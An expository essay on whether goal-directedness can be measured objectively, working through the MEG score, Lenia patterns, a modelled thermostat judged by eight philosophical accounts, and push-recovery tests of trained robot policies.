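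In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes toward it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A goal-directed mouse may be clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues considered every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they took the most random policy that achieves it. These model policies all have the form "go toward the cheese with probability $q$". The score compares the predictions of the best of them with blind guessing:

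$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{m \in M_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log m(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n} \right) \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under study, $M_U$ is the set of model policies for the utility function $U$, $D$ is a decision with $n$ options, and $S$ is what the policy observes. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

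For the mouse, the best model has $q = 0.8$. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2$, or −0.50 in natural logarithms. Guessing gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance counts as goal-directed under MEG unless one adds a minus sign. Doubling the utilities leaves every score unchanged.

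MEG doesn't solve the equilibrium problem. If we treat a marble's direction as a choice between left and right, the marble scores 0.69 as well, because assuming its goal is the bottom of the bowl lets us predict every roll. MEG also doesn't require disturbing the system, so a policy can score high on ordinary runs and still fail when it meets an obstacle.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and gains 10 points for reaching the goal square at the top right. It loses 10 on a cliff square and 1 anywhere else, and with probability 0.3 a wind carries it one square farther up than it intended. The more often a policy acted at random, the closer its score was to zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for that goal fell even though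 the policies were optimal, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so were better predicted by a narrower goal than the one they had been given.

MEG depends on the choice of variables as much as the count of bits does. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues thought it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that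 a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the variables were the wrong ones.

One of their theorems shows why it is hard to tell ends from means. If a policy can affect a result only through some intermediate variable, the policy scores at least as high for that variable as for the result. A mouse that can get cheese only by reaching a certain square scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

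### Can anyone fix the description?

One proposed fix is to use the simplest description that predicts the system. This description leaves out the carousel's lights if they don't help to predict its position, but includes them if someone wants to predict the lights. Simplicity also depends on the language used. Kolmogorov complexity defines a description's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommended it as a fact about the world, since an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. The shortest programs in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. That amount hardly matters for a very long description, but it could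 easily exceed the carousel's 4 bits.

Another way to avoid the observer's choices is to describe every system by its atoms, as Flint wanted. But a reader objected that different states of a closed physical system never merge. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a switch that decides whether the world survives is at 0 or 1, and someone who doesn't know which forces it to 1. The second law of thermodynamics requires her to release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, for instance as a photon of waste heat. If we record only the switch, two possible states have become one, which scores 1 bit, but if we also record where the heat went, there are still two possible states and the score is zero. Yudkowsky accepted the consequence that optimization is possible only because people care about some variables and not others.

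It is more practical to test systems against a fixed list of disturbances. An engineer can subject two heating systems to the same open windows and cold nights and count how often each one recovers. Also recording the indicator lights on one of them doesn't change that count. The method works only for systems similar enough to share a list, and no list suits both a heating system and a salmon.

### Four patterns and a blind region

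Cool and colleagues subjected four self-maintaining patterns in Lenia to a single type of disturbance. A Lenia cell normally takes a weighted average of the cells within a certain radius, and grows or decays accordingly. Cool and colleagues made parts of the grid invisible. If $A$ is the grid, $K$ is the set of weights, and $B$ is 1 in a blind region and 0 elsewhere, each cell's average becomes

$$U = \frac{K * \big(A\,(1 - B)\big)}{K * (1 - B)},$$

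where the star means summing over the neighborhood with those weights. The division scales up the cells that remain visible, so a blind cell counts as missing and not as empty.

Deciding whether a pattern had recovered took several choices. Cool and colleagues recorded 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern, sorted the active cells in each snapshot from highest to lowest value, and took the median at each rank as the pattern's typical profile. The distance between two profiles $a$ and $b$ of length $m$ is the average difference between their entries:

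$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |a_i - b_i|.$$

They counted a pattern as recovered once its distance from the typical profile, averaged over five consecutive frames, was below the largest distance in the undisturbed snapshots. They counted it as dead if the sum of all cell values fell below 0.01. The remaining patterns had either exploded across the grid or turned into something else.

They then built ten environments with blind regions of different shapes and sizes. Each pattern started from the center of each environment in 360 directions and ran for 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs. In a second experiment, they put a permanent blind patch of 3 by 3 cells on each active cell of a pattern in turn.

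| Pattern | In the ten environments | With a blind patch on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Turned away and survived longest on average | Died if the patch was at the center of its leading edge; turned by up to nearly 180° if it was close by |
| K4s | Followed edges, then left in a new direction; sometimes collapsed into another shape and came out heading back | Died at a few places, which lay behind places that caused large turns |
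| K6s | Often followed edges | Never died, though some patches made it explode or change form; turned only weakly |
| S1s | Died when it met a blind region | Died if the patch was almost anywhere along its front |

Three of the four patterns showed avoidance, though nobody designed Lenia's rules to produce it. O2u began turning before its body reached a blind region, because its outer cells average over neighbors some distance away. It turned best when it approached at an angle. A patch on one side of a pattern generally made it turn toward the other side.

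Large turns came only after long recoveries in which the pattern's shape became badly distorted. The spots that caused these turns were next to the spots that destroyed the pattern. But many long, distorted recoveries produced little turning, so coming close to destruction seems necessary for a large turn but not sufficient.

Cool and colleagues explain this by noting that the attractor determines a pattern's shape but not its heading. A pattern that reaches the edge of its basin can therefore regain its shape but face a different way, which an observer would count as a return to its target when recording shape but not when recording heading. The experiment also suggests that a pattern can be hard to kill without being good at steering, since no patch killed K6s but it turned only weakly.

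Cool and colleagues sampled only one slice of a basin, using one type of disturbance and four stable patterns they chose. Mapping a whole basin would be computationally intractable for a system with so many variables. Their distance also ignores where the cells are, so a scrambled pattern with the right values would count as recovered, although they report that the distance reliably separates the outcomes they cared about. They don't know why only some of Lenia's rules link disturbances to turning. The shape of a basin also doesn't explain by itself why these patterns turn away from blind regions rather than toward them. Cool and colleagues think the patterns' goal, if they have one, may be to keep their shape, and turning away would be a way to do that.

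### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. They say a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system someone uses it to describe. They argue largely by changing the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed toward whatever the agent can't influence.

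That conclusion seems wrong, because MEG gives every mouse in an empty grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard mention this in a note and reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behavior is equally goal-directed. But a mouse that scores zero isn't highly goal-directed just because no mouse in that grid could score higher. The example does raise the problem of Scheffler's cat again, since a mouse that searches hard for absent cheese still scores zero.

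A better objection replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero. If it also depends on how soon the mouse gets there, the mouse's moves affect the utility and the score can be positive. The score therefore depends on which model we use, and nothing about the mouse determines that choice.

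Their most general objection is a version of Scheffler's problem of multiple goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese right now. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always another condition to test.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence. Unless one solution works for both tasks, testing a network on examples of each would show which it had learned, so the information would be in the weights in a form the program couldn't detect. They admit that the program's limitations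 may explain the result.

Instead of measuring goal-directedness, they recommend putting systems into realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without assuming that the systems have mental states. Defenders of the system-property view would have little reason to object, because Nagel treated persistence as one of the two signs of a goal.

### Do people project goals onto nature?

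Okasha gives three reasons for doubting that goal-directedness in biology is an objective feature of the world. Biologists seldom use the term, apart from neuroscientists and psychologists. Philosophers apply it to very different processes, and we learn nothing about how a salamander regrows a leg by studying how a salmon finds its stream. And psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth have in common only that both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. On this view, called projectivism, we project goals onto nature rather than discover them there.

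The second reason is the strongest, but it proves less than Okasha suggests. Flight is a real feature of both birds and helicopters, even though wings and rotors work differently. Some results also carry over from one goal-directed system to another. For example, too much gain makes corrections overshoot in both a shower tap and a steam engine. As for psychology, a tendency to see goals where there are none doesn't show that no system is goal-directed.

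One of Okasha's own examples helps separate what people project from what they observe. Hunting *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they seem to plan the route. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, so the planning was a projection. But the spiders do reach their prey by a roundabout path, and the system-property view is a claim only about that behavior.

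Okasha thinks goals are objective only if goal-directed processes share an internal mechanism. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior, as when an animal compares the represented goal with its actual state. He isn't sure this would cover a growing tadpole. This account would also shift the question from what a system does to what its inner states represent.

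Nagel had similar doubts about his own theory. In the 1961 passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, he also asked whether the same system might often be classified differently depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions. By 1977, his requirement that a system's variables be independent meant only that no *known* law connects them, so a new discovery could change which systems qualify. He accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science.

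### A realist reply

A realist about goals can accept that every score depends on a description and still look for facts that don't. For example, whether two cars collide doesn't depend on the reference frame used to measure their speeds. The aquarium controller scores 2 bits or 6.8 depending on the unit, but in either unit it brings the water to the same condition from the same starting conditions. Relabeling a system's states preserves its attractors and basins, as long as no states are merged or split and nearby states stay near each other. Adding the ten lights doesn't stop the carousel from returning to position 0 either.

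Nagel's rule that the more inclusive range ranks higher also holds in any units, because changing units doesn't affect whether one range of disturbances contains another. The observer's choices still matter when they leave variables out of the description. For example, recording only the shape of the Lenia pattern O2u leaves out its heading. But O2u regains its shape and not its heading, regardless of which one interests us.

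Experiments can also rule out goals that fit the behavior so far. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would still predict what a system does after someone intervenes, while a spurious one would predict it only in familiar conditions. Psychologists already run similar tests on animals. In one that Okasha describes, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. If the rat still presses the lever, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson calls the pressing a habit. The experimenter chooses what to test, but the result depends on what the rat does.

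This reply doesn't provide a single scale for goal-directedness. Nagel's rule can't rank a salmon against a heating system, just as it couldn't rank the two animals with different kidneys and muscles. Anyone who wants a ranking has to decide how much each disturbance should count.

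## Is a thermostat goal-directed?

A thermostat is simple enough that we can describe everything it does. Most are switches that close when the sensor is colder than the temperature set on the dial and open when it is warmer. In older models the sensor is a bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that bend as they warm because one expands more than the other.

### A heated room

Suppose the switch controls a heater in a room and someone sets the dial at 20 °C. It is 5 °C outside. The room loses heat at 0.1 per hour times the difference between inside and outside, and the heater adds 3 °C per hour while it runs. If $T$ is the room's temperature and $T_{\text{out}}$ the temperature outside, then

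$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + 3u,$$

where $u$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off.

At 20 °C the room loses 1.5 °C per hour, half of what the heater can add, so the heater has to run half the time to hold that temperature. If it ran all the time, the room would warm until it was losing 3 °C per hour, which happens at 35 °C. The heater can therefore hold 20 °C easily, and it can warm the room from 5 °C to 20 °C in about seven hours.

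A real thermostat switch needs a gap between its on and off points, or it would turn on and off rapidly. If it turns the heat on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, and the room takes 40 minutes to warm between those temperatures and 40 minutes to cool back, the attractor is strictly a cycle, and the target set is a band one degree wide.

Opening a window raises the loss rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and the highest temperature the heater can maintain drops to 5 + 3/0.3, or 15 °C. After an hour, the room has cooled to about 18.7 °C. If someone then shuts the window, the room takes another 50 minutes to get back to 20 °C. If the window stays open, the room settles at 15 °C with the heater running continuously.

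With the window shut, the heater can warm the room to at most 30 degrees above the outside temperature, so the thermostat can't keep the room at 20 °C when it is colder than −10 °C outside. It also fails when it is warmer than 20 °C outside, because it can't cool the room. The table compares this room with one whose heater is stuck on.

| Conditions | Time the heater runs under the thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with heater stuck on |
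|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C outside | 0% | 25 °C | 55 °C |
| 5 °C outside | 50% | 20 °C | 35 °C |
| −5 °C outside | 83% | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| −15 °C outside | 100% | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| 5 °C outside, window open | 100% | 15 °C | 15 °C |

Both rooms return to their previous temperature after a single disturbance. If guests warm the second room from 35 to 37 °C, it cools back to 35 °C after they leave. But the second room's temperature rises and falls degree for degree with the temperature outside, while the first room stays at 20 °C across a 30-degree range of outdoor temperatures.

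With the window open, the first room also returns to 15 after a disturbance, so on a pure convergence account its target is now 15. But the heater runs the whole time, so a room with no switch would behave identically. It seems better to say that the room is failing to reach 20, because if someone shuts the window, it warms to 20 and stops there, although the heater could take it to 35.

### Finding the target

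A thermostat restores its sensor's reading, which normally matches the room's temperature, so the evidence above doesn't show that the target is a room temperature. If a lamp beside the sensor warms it by 4 °C without noticeably warming the room, a thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater off when the sensor is at 20 °C and the room is at 16 °C, and the room stays at 16 °C.

The heater responds differently to the lamp than to the open window, which counts against the view that the target is still a room at 20 and the lamp is just another obstacle. With the window open, the heater runs at full capacity and still can't reach 20. When the lamp is on, the heater could easily warm the room to 20, but it is off almost two-thirds of the time.

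Turning the dial to 22 gives the system a new target and leaves it almost as robust, since control now fails at outside temperatures below −8 °C instead of −10. This is retargetability in Flint's sense. A reader of his essay noticed that making the sensor read low has the same effect as turning up the dial, while changes between the decision and the room don't retarget the system. If we double the heater's power with the dial at 20, the room stays at 20 and the heater runs a quarter of the time instead of half. An experimenter who had never seen a dial could use such changes to find out which part sets the target.

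### The switch or the room?

People disagree about whether the goal-directed system is the thermostat itself or the room with the thermostat in it. Heylighen and Joslyn's page on Principia Cybernetica Web gives a room with a thermostat as the classic simple example. Tugby says that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed systems, and *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a page by Heylighen's research group CLEA, also lists thermostats.

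If we move the switch to an unheated shed, its contacts still open and close as the shed warms and cools, but nothing brings the shed back to 20 degrees. The switch alone therefore has no target temperature. The room alone drifts toward the outside temperature. Only the switch, heater and room together return to 20 degrees, so when we say the thermostat has the goal, we are naming the whole system after the part that sets its target.

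The energy test of 1943 gives odd results here. The switch is passive because it controls energy that remains outside it, as a soaring bird does. A boiler with its own oil tank is active, but an electric heater is passive if we read the test literally, because the current from the mains powers its output directly. We could make the heater active by including the power station in the system, but it is hard to believe that a heating system is no longer purposeful once an electric heater replaces its oil boiler.

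### Eight verdicts

The table applies eight accounts to the whole system of switch, heater, fuel and room. "Stated" means that the account's author gives the verdict, and "inferred" means that the verdict follows from the account's definition or a similar example.

| Account | Verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Yes (inferred) | The gap between reading and setting controls the heater, and they called servomechanisms intrinsically purposeful | Using mains electricity and leaving the power station out of the system |
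| Sommerhoff | Yes (inferred) | The weather affects both the heat lost and the heat supplied, and the two match between −10 and 20 °C | Jamming the switch, so that the heat supplied no longer depends on the weather |
| Braithwaite | Yes (inferred) | A cold room reaches 20 °C under many outside conditions | Very little, since a heater stuck on also passes |
| Nagel | Yes (inferred) | The heater compensates for changes that would otherwise take the room away from 20 °C | Jamming the switch |
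| Bedau | Probably yes (inferred) | The system benefits the people in the room | Nobody ever benefiting from it or intending it to be useful |
| Wright | Yes (inferred) | Engineers chose this way of switching because it holds a temperature | The system coming together by accident, if "because" refers to history |
| Heylighen | Yes (stated) | Staying at 20 °C takes work, because the room would otherwise cool to 5 °C | Weather of exactly 20 °C, when the room needs no heat |
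| Flint | Yes (inferred) | The room reaches a narrow band from a wide range of temperatures and recovers from pushes | Very little: unplugging the heater moves the target to 5 °C |

The verdicts for Nagel and Bedau are inferred from their remarks about the Watt governor. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel calls an engine with a governor goal-directed with respect to a certain speed of its driving wheel. Bedau counts the governor as useful to people, but his verdict is only "probably" because he doesn't think usefulness is enough for a goal.

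The eight accounts give the same answer for the thermostat but different answers for slightly altered versions of it. The most surprising result is that, on Braithwaite's account, a heater stuck on has the same variancy as the thermostat when the goal is for the room to reach 20 °C. If the room starts at 15, both heaters bring it to 20 whenever the outside temperature is above −10. Braithwaite's chain of events ends when the goal first occurs, so it doesn't matter that the stuck heater then keeps warming the room past 20. Their variancies differ if the goal is changed to "has stayed within half a degree of 20 for a day", because in steady weather the stuck heater could achieve that only if the outside temperature was within half a degree of −10.

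A room with a stuck heater also meets Heylighen's requirement that the attractor be far from equilibrium, because it needs a constant supply of energy to stay at 35 °C and returns to that temperature after a disturbance. The page on Principia Cybernetica Web adds that a goal-directed system must "actively intervene" to maintain its goal. This excludes the stuck heater if intervening means responding to a gap between the actual temperature and the target, but then negative feedback distinguishes the two rooms, and the flow of energy is irrelevant.

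### Whose goal is it?

The fact that people gave a thermostat its goal isn't enough to make the goal theirs rather than the thermostat's. Many people who accept the argument so far would still say that the goal belongs to whoever made the thermostat or turned the dial. Heylighen and Joslyn call thermostats and automatic pilots "allopoietic", meaning that their function is to produce something other than themselves, and say that designers construct their primary goals in them. But they also say that natural selection built the goal of survival into living things, so a goal can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. Sheepdogs, for example, are themselves trying to move the sheep, even though breeders gave them much of their tendency to herd.

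López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behavior. They distinguish these systems by the origin of their norms, the standards by which a system can do well or badly. A user or designer assigns a thermostat its function, as with a hammer or an engine. An organism's parts help maintain the system that allows those same parts to keep working.

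The comparison with a hammer overlooks that a thermostat system returns the room to a particular temperature. Assigning a hammer the job of keeping a room at 20 degrees has no effect on the room. If a manufacturer misprints a thermostat's dial so that the mark for 20 gives 23, a tenant who wants 20 degrees and sets the dial to 20 will have a room that returns to 23. The system's target is therefore distinct from the tenant's goal, even though that goal explains why the thermostat is there.

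López-Díaz and Gershenson are right, however, that failure means something different for an organism. When the lamp keeps the room at 16 °C, the tenant is cold, but the thermostat works as well as before and will last just as long. A 4 °C fall in a person's body temperature would threaten the organs that regulate it.

Their theory separates four conditions that people often run together:

- *Autonomy* is a system's ability to regenerate the structures that make its own activity possible, while matter flows through it.
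- *Goal-directedness* is maintaining or attaining an organization that keeps the system viable.
- *Agency* also requires the system to anticipate possible futures and adjust its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
- *Open-endedness* is the ability to rebuild the variables and norms by which the system's future viability is defined.

A thermostat seems to fail all four, including goal-directedness in this sense, because warming the room doesn't help the thermostat survive. López-Díaz and Gershenson think restoring an attractor isn't enough for agency, because that condition would admit too many systems. Nagel could agree, since he wasn't trying to define agents.

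Mossio and Bich (2017) argue that causal circularity, such as a feedback loop, is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have goals of its own. In their view, the system must also determine itself by producing its own constraints, the structures that channel the flow of energy and matter through it. A thermostat system is circular because the heater warms the room and the room's warmth opens the switch, but neither the heater nor the warmth makes the switch. A cell's metabolism, by contrast, makes the membrane and enzymes it depends on.

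Suppose the heater's own water pipes run through the room, and someone sets the dial at 5 °C to stop them from freezing. If the thermostat fails in a hard frost, the pipes burst and the heating never works again. The system is now maintaining a condition of its own survival. *A Matter of Time* might still exclude it for lack of autonomy, and Mossio and Bich certainly would, because heat doesn't make or repair pipes. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) instead attributes goals to systems far from equilibrium that acquire reliable, history-dependent information about their surroundings and use it to control their own viability. The frost thermostat comes close to meeting this condition, although a simple switch keeps no record of the past. So anyone who grants goals only to self-maintaining systems has to decide whether protecting itself is enough or a system must also build itself.

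Organisms also do things that don't maintain them. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. We can treat the colony as the system that maintains itself, but then the bee's goal belongs to the colony much as the thermostat's belongs to the household.

### A heater that cools

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason for discounting the thermostat. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any valve, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

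Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. Heading left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.70, because the mouse will usually slip to the right. A mouse that knows about the change, perhaps from repeated trials, should switch. If it does, Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent.

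They apply the same test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater starts to cool the room. In the model room, the unit would lower the temperature by 3 °C per hour while the switch was closed. The switch would stay closed as the room got colder, and the temperature would fall to −25 °C, 30 degrees below the outside temperature. A person at the switch would turn the unit off and put up with the outside temperature of 5 °C. On a 30 °C day, the same unit could hold the room at 20 °C if the switch closed above 20 °C instead of below it. The thermostat doesn't make that change, so a room that starts above 20 °C warms to 30 °C, and one that starts below 20 °C cools to 0 °C.

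Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the switch the other way round. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it can therefore adapt, so it is an agent by their definition. They admit that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

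This makes the designer's role more precise, but it doesn't restrict agency to systems with living parts. Ashby's homeostat found new settings after he reversed a connection. If the same were done to a room controller built on that principle, it would try other settings while the room stayed cold for a time, and it might find one that worked. It would then seem to meet the definition without its designer, even though it only tries settings at random.

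It is hard to decide what counts as a change of policy. If someone opens the window a crack and the loss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the thermostat runs the heater 75 percent of the time instead of 50, but it still follows the same rule, "on below 20". The person at the switch may also have followed a single rule all along, "do whatever brings the room closest to 20".

Kenton and colleagues address this with two kinds of variable. Some describe what happens on a particular occasion, such as where the mouse goes. Others, called mechanism variables, describe how those depend on one another, such as the mouse's decision rule or the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter can then change how slippery the ice is in every trial, let the mouse finish learning, and check whether its decision rule has changed. Kenton and colleagues have to assume a well-specified procedure for measuring and setting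 both kinds of variable, so the observer's choice of description matters here too.

They also call adaptation a test for goal-directed influence, because they think only a system that would adapt can be said to be *trying* to influence something in a systematic way. By that standard the thermostat isn't trying to warm the room. It recovers when something changes the room's temperature, but it wouldn't recover if its heater started cooling the room. The definitions of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel don't require it to recover from that reversal.

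### Does the thermostat believe that the room is cold?

John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we may legitimately ascribe three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. We may also ascribe to it the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy didn't think anyone needed these ascriptions to understand thermostats. He used such a simple machine because it makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

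He also considered ascribing two beliefs to the thermostat, one about what the temperature is and one about what it should be, which would be useful for describing thermometer errors. With the lamp beside the sensor, we could say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and falsely believes that it is at 20. But we could equally say that it wants the *sensor* at 20 and is right about the sensor, because a simple thermostat's behavior fits both descriptions.

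Daniel Dennett discussed this looseness in *True Believers* (1981). The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different inputs and outputs, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature in particular. He then imagined giving the thermostat more ways to sense and heat the room. The richer the system becomes, the fewer other settings it would fit without internal changes, and the more specific its beliefs can be. Even a second sensor across the room helps with the lamp, because the room stays at 20 if the switch responds to the colder of the two readings.

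Dennett thought there was no sharp point at which such a system starts to have real beliefs. He held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires. For the simple thermostat, the ascription adds almost nothing, because the rule "on below 20, off above" is just as short and accurate. So we can say that the heated room is directed at 20 °C without deciding whether the thermostat has beliefs.

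A thermostat can be goal-directed without planning. Suppose the temperature outside is about to fall from 5 °C to −15 °C for eight hours. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C until the cold arrives, and by morning the room is at about 17 °C. A controller with a weather forecast could have warmed the room to 24 °C beforehand, which would have left it at about 19 °C in the morning. The thermostat's heater is powerful enough to do this, but the thermostat responds only to the current temperature reading.

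Tugby similarly thinks that functional explanations in science don't imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. None of the eight accounts in the table requires the system to feel anything, either. The model room would return to 20 in the same way whether or not anything in it felt the cold.

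## Is a trained policy goal-directed?

A thermostat's rule fits in one line, but a trained policy's rule can take millions of numbers, and nobody chooses them one by one. Engineers choose a reward, a score for how well things are going, and a training program adjusts the numbers until the policy gets a higher score. We then have to find out whether the trained policy returns to a target, and to which one.

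### The network and the loop

Flint cites an AI system that identifies faces in photographs as one that isn't an optimizing system. It uses a feed-forward network, which carries nothing over from one input to the next. If someone smudges a photograph, the network may give the wrong name, and nothing it does afterward corrects the error.

Suppose we mount a camera on a motor and train a similar network to estimate how far a face is from the center of the picture. The motor turns the camera by that amount, so when the person walks to the left, the camera follows and the face returns to the center. The network does much the same calculation as before, but its output now changes its next input, so the whole arrangement has a target and a basin. The same is true of a network that reads a game's screen and presses its buttons.

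Judging the network alone is therefore like judging a thermostat's switch in an unheated shed. A pendulum experiment in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much the rest of the loop matters. A policy learned to balance a pendulum on a moving cart by practicing on a simplified model. In that model, it stabilized the pendulum from 26,583 of 80,979 starting states, or about 33 percent. When the same policy controlled a more realistic model of the laboratory apparatus, it succeeded from only 16,318, or about 20 percent, although the network was identical. (These aren't percentages of the whole state space, because the experimenters concentrated on the outer edge of the basin.)

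### How training shapes a basin

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives rewards, and changes so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The training program tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $s_0$ is a starting state drawn from the training distribution $\rho_0$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

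The formula doesn't include a target. A policy acquires one if returning to certain states happens to be a good way to earn reward. The formula also gives no weight to states that never occur in training.

Suppose a robot lives in a corridor of 100 squares with a charging dock at square 50, and earns a point for every step it spends there. Every training run starts within 10 squares of the dock. One policy moves toward the dock from everywhere. Another moves toward it from squares 40 to 60 and away from it everywhere else. The first has a basin of 100 squares and the second a basin of 21, but both earn the same reward in training. The reward therefore gives neither policy an advantage, though the first may be more likely because networks often extend a pattern beyond their training examples.

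Engineers can widen a basin by training on more of the state space. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, trained a simulated humanoid robot that started standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back. Whenever it got upright, they pushed it hard enough to knock it down again. With the finished policy, the robot stood up in 93.4 percent of 10,000 simulated trials, taking 5 seconds on average. In most failures, it got stuck in a position from which it couldn't finish standing up in time.

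They also trained a version without the extra balance information, the rewards based on it, or the gradual increase in difficulty. That robot never rose from the ground. Since they removed all three at once, the result doesn't show which the robot needed.

Widening a basin in one place can shrink it in another, because a correction that fixes one failure may interfere with a run that would have succeeded. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, kept a trained controller fixed and added recovery skills that could take over only in states absent from a protected set of successful runs. They tested this on two motions for each of two simulated humanoids. Across 192 pushes held out of training, the new skills added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original controller's successes. Without the restriction, the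 controllers recovered in 33 more cases but could no longer complete eight of the protected runs.

### Pushing robots

Roboticists routinely test what Nagel called persistence. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid robot on the torso and counted it as recovered if it never tilted more than 45 degrees and was standing stably again within 10 seconds. Liu had trained the robot with pushes of 50 to 200 newtons, and ran 200 trials at each test force.

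| Force (newtons) | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered (%) | 100 | 100 | 85 | 79 | 68 | 68 |

The policy still recovers about two times in three at forces not used in training, so its basin extends beyond the training forces. But the effect of a push also depends on how long it lasts. Liu describes the training pushes as lasting one control step, or 0.02 seconds, and the test pushes as lasting 0.1 seconds. If that is right, even the weakest test push gave the robot more momentum (5 newton-seconds) than the strongest training push (4 newton-seconds), and every test push in the table was outside the training range in momentum.

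Some of the other results are puzzling. In a second experiment, the policy recovered in 93.5 percent of runs at 150 newtons under normal conditions instead of 85 percent, a large difference for 200 runs. The policy also recovered in 75.5 percent of runs when Liu made the robot's upper body 25 percent heavier, but in 99 percent when he also added slippery ground and delayed signals. Liu suggests that several changes together give the policy more information about what is different. If so, a worse disturbance can be easier to recover from, and we can't map a basin by finding the largest push a robot survives and assuming it survives every smaller one. Li and colleagues avoid that assumption when they look for the limits of a controller's abilities.

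How well a trained policy recovers also depends on the direction of the disturbance. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot received more than 300 pushes from all sides and generally withstood those to its back and sides better than those to its front. The robot in *LocoWM* (2026) coped with larger sideways pushes than forward or backward ones. *ADP* (2026) gives each policy a single score, the largest impulse at which it still recovers more than 80 percent of the time, averaged over four directions. The best policy scored 115.5 newton-seconds, but an average like this doesn't show whether the robot is weaker in one direction.

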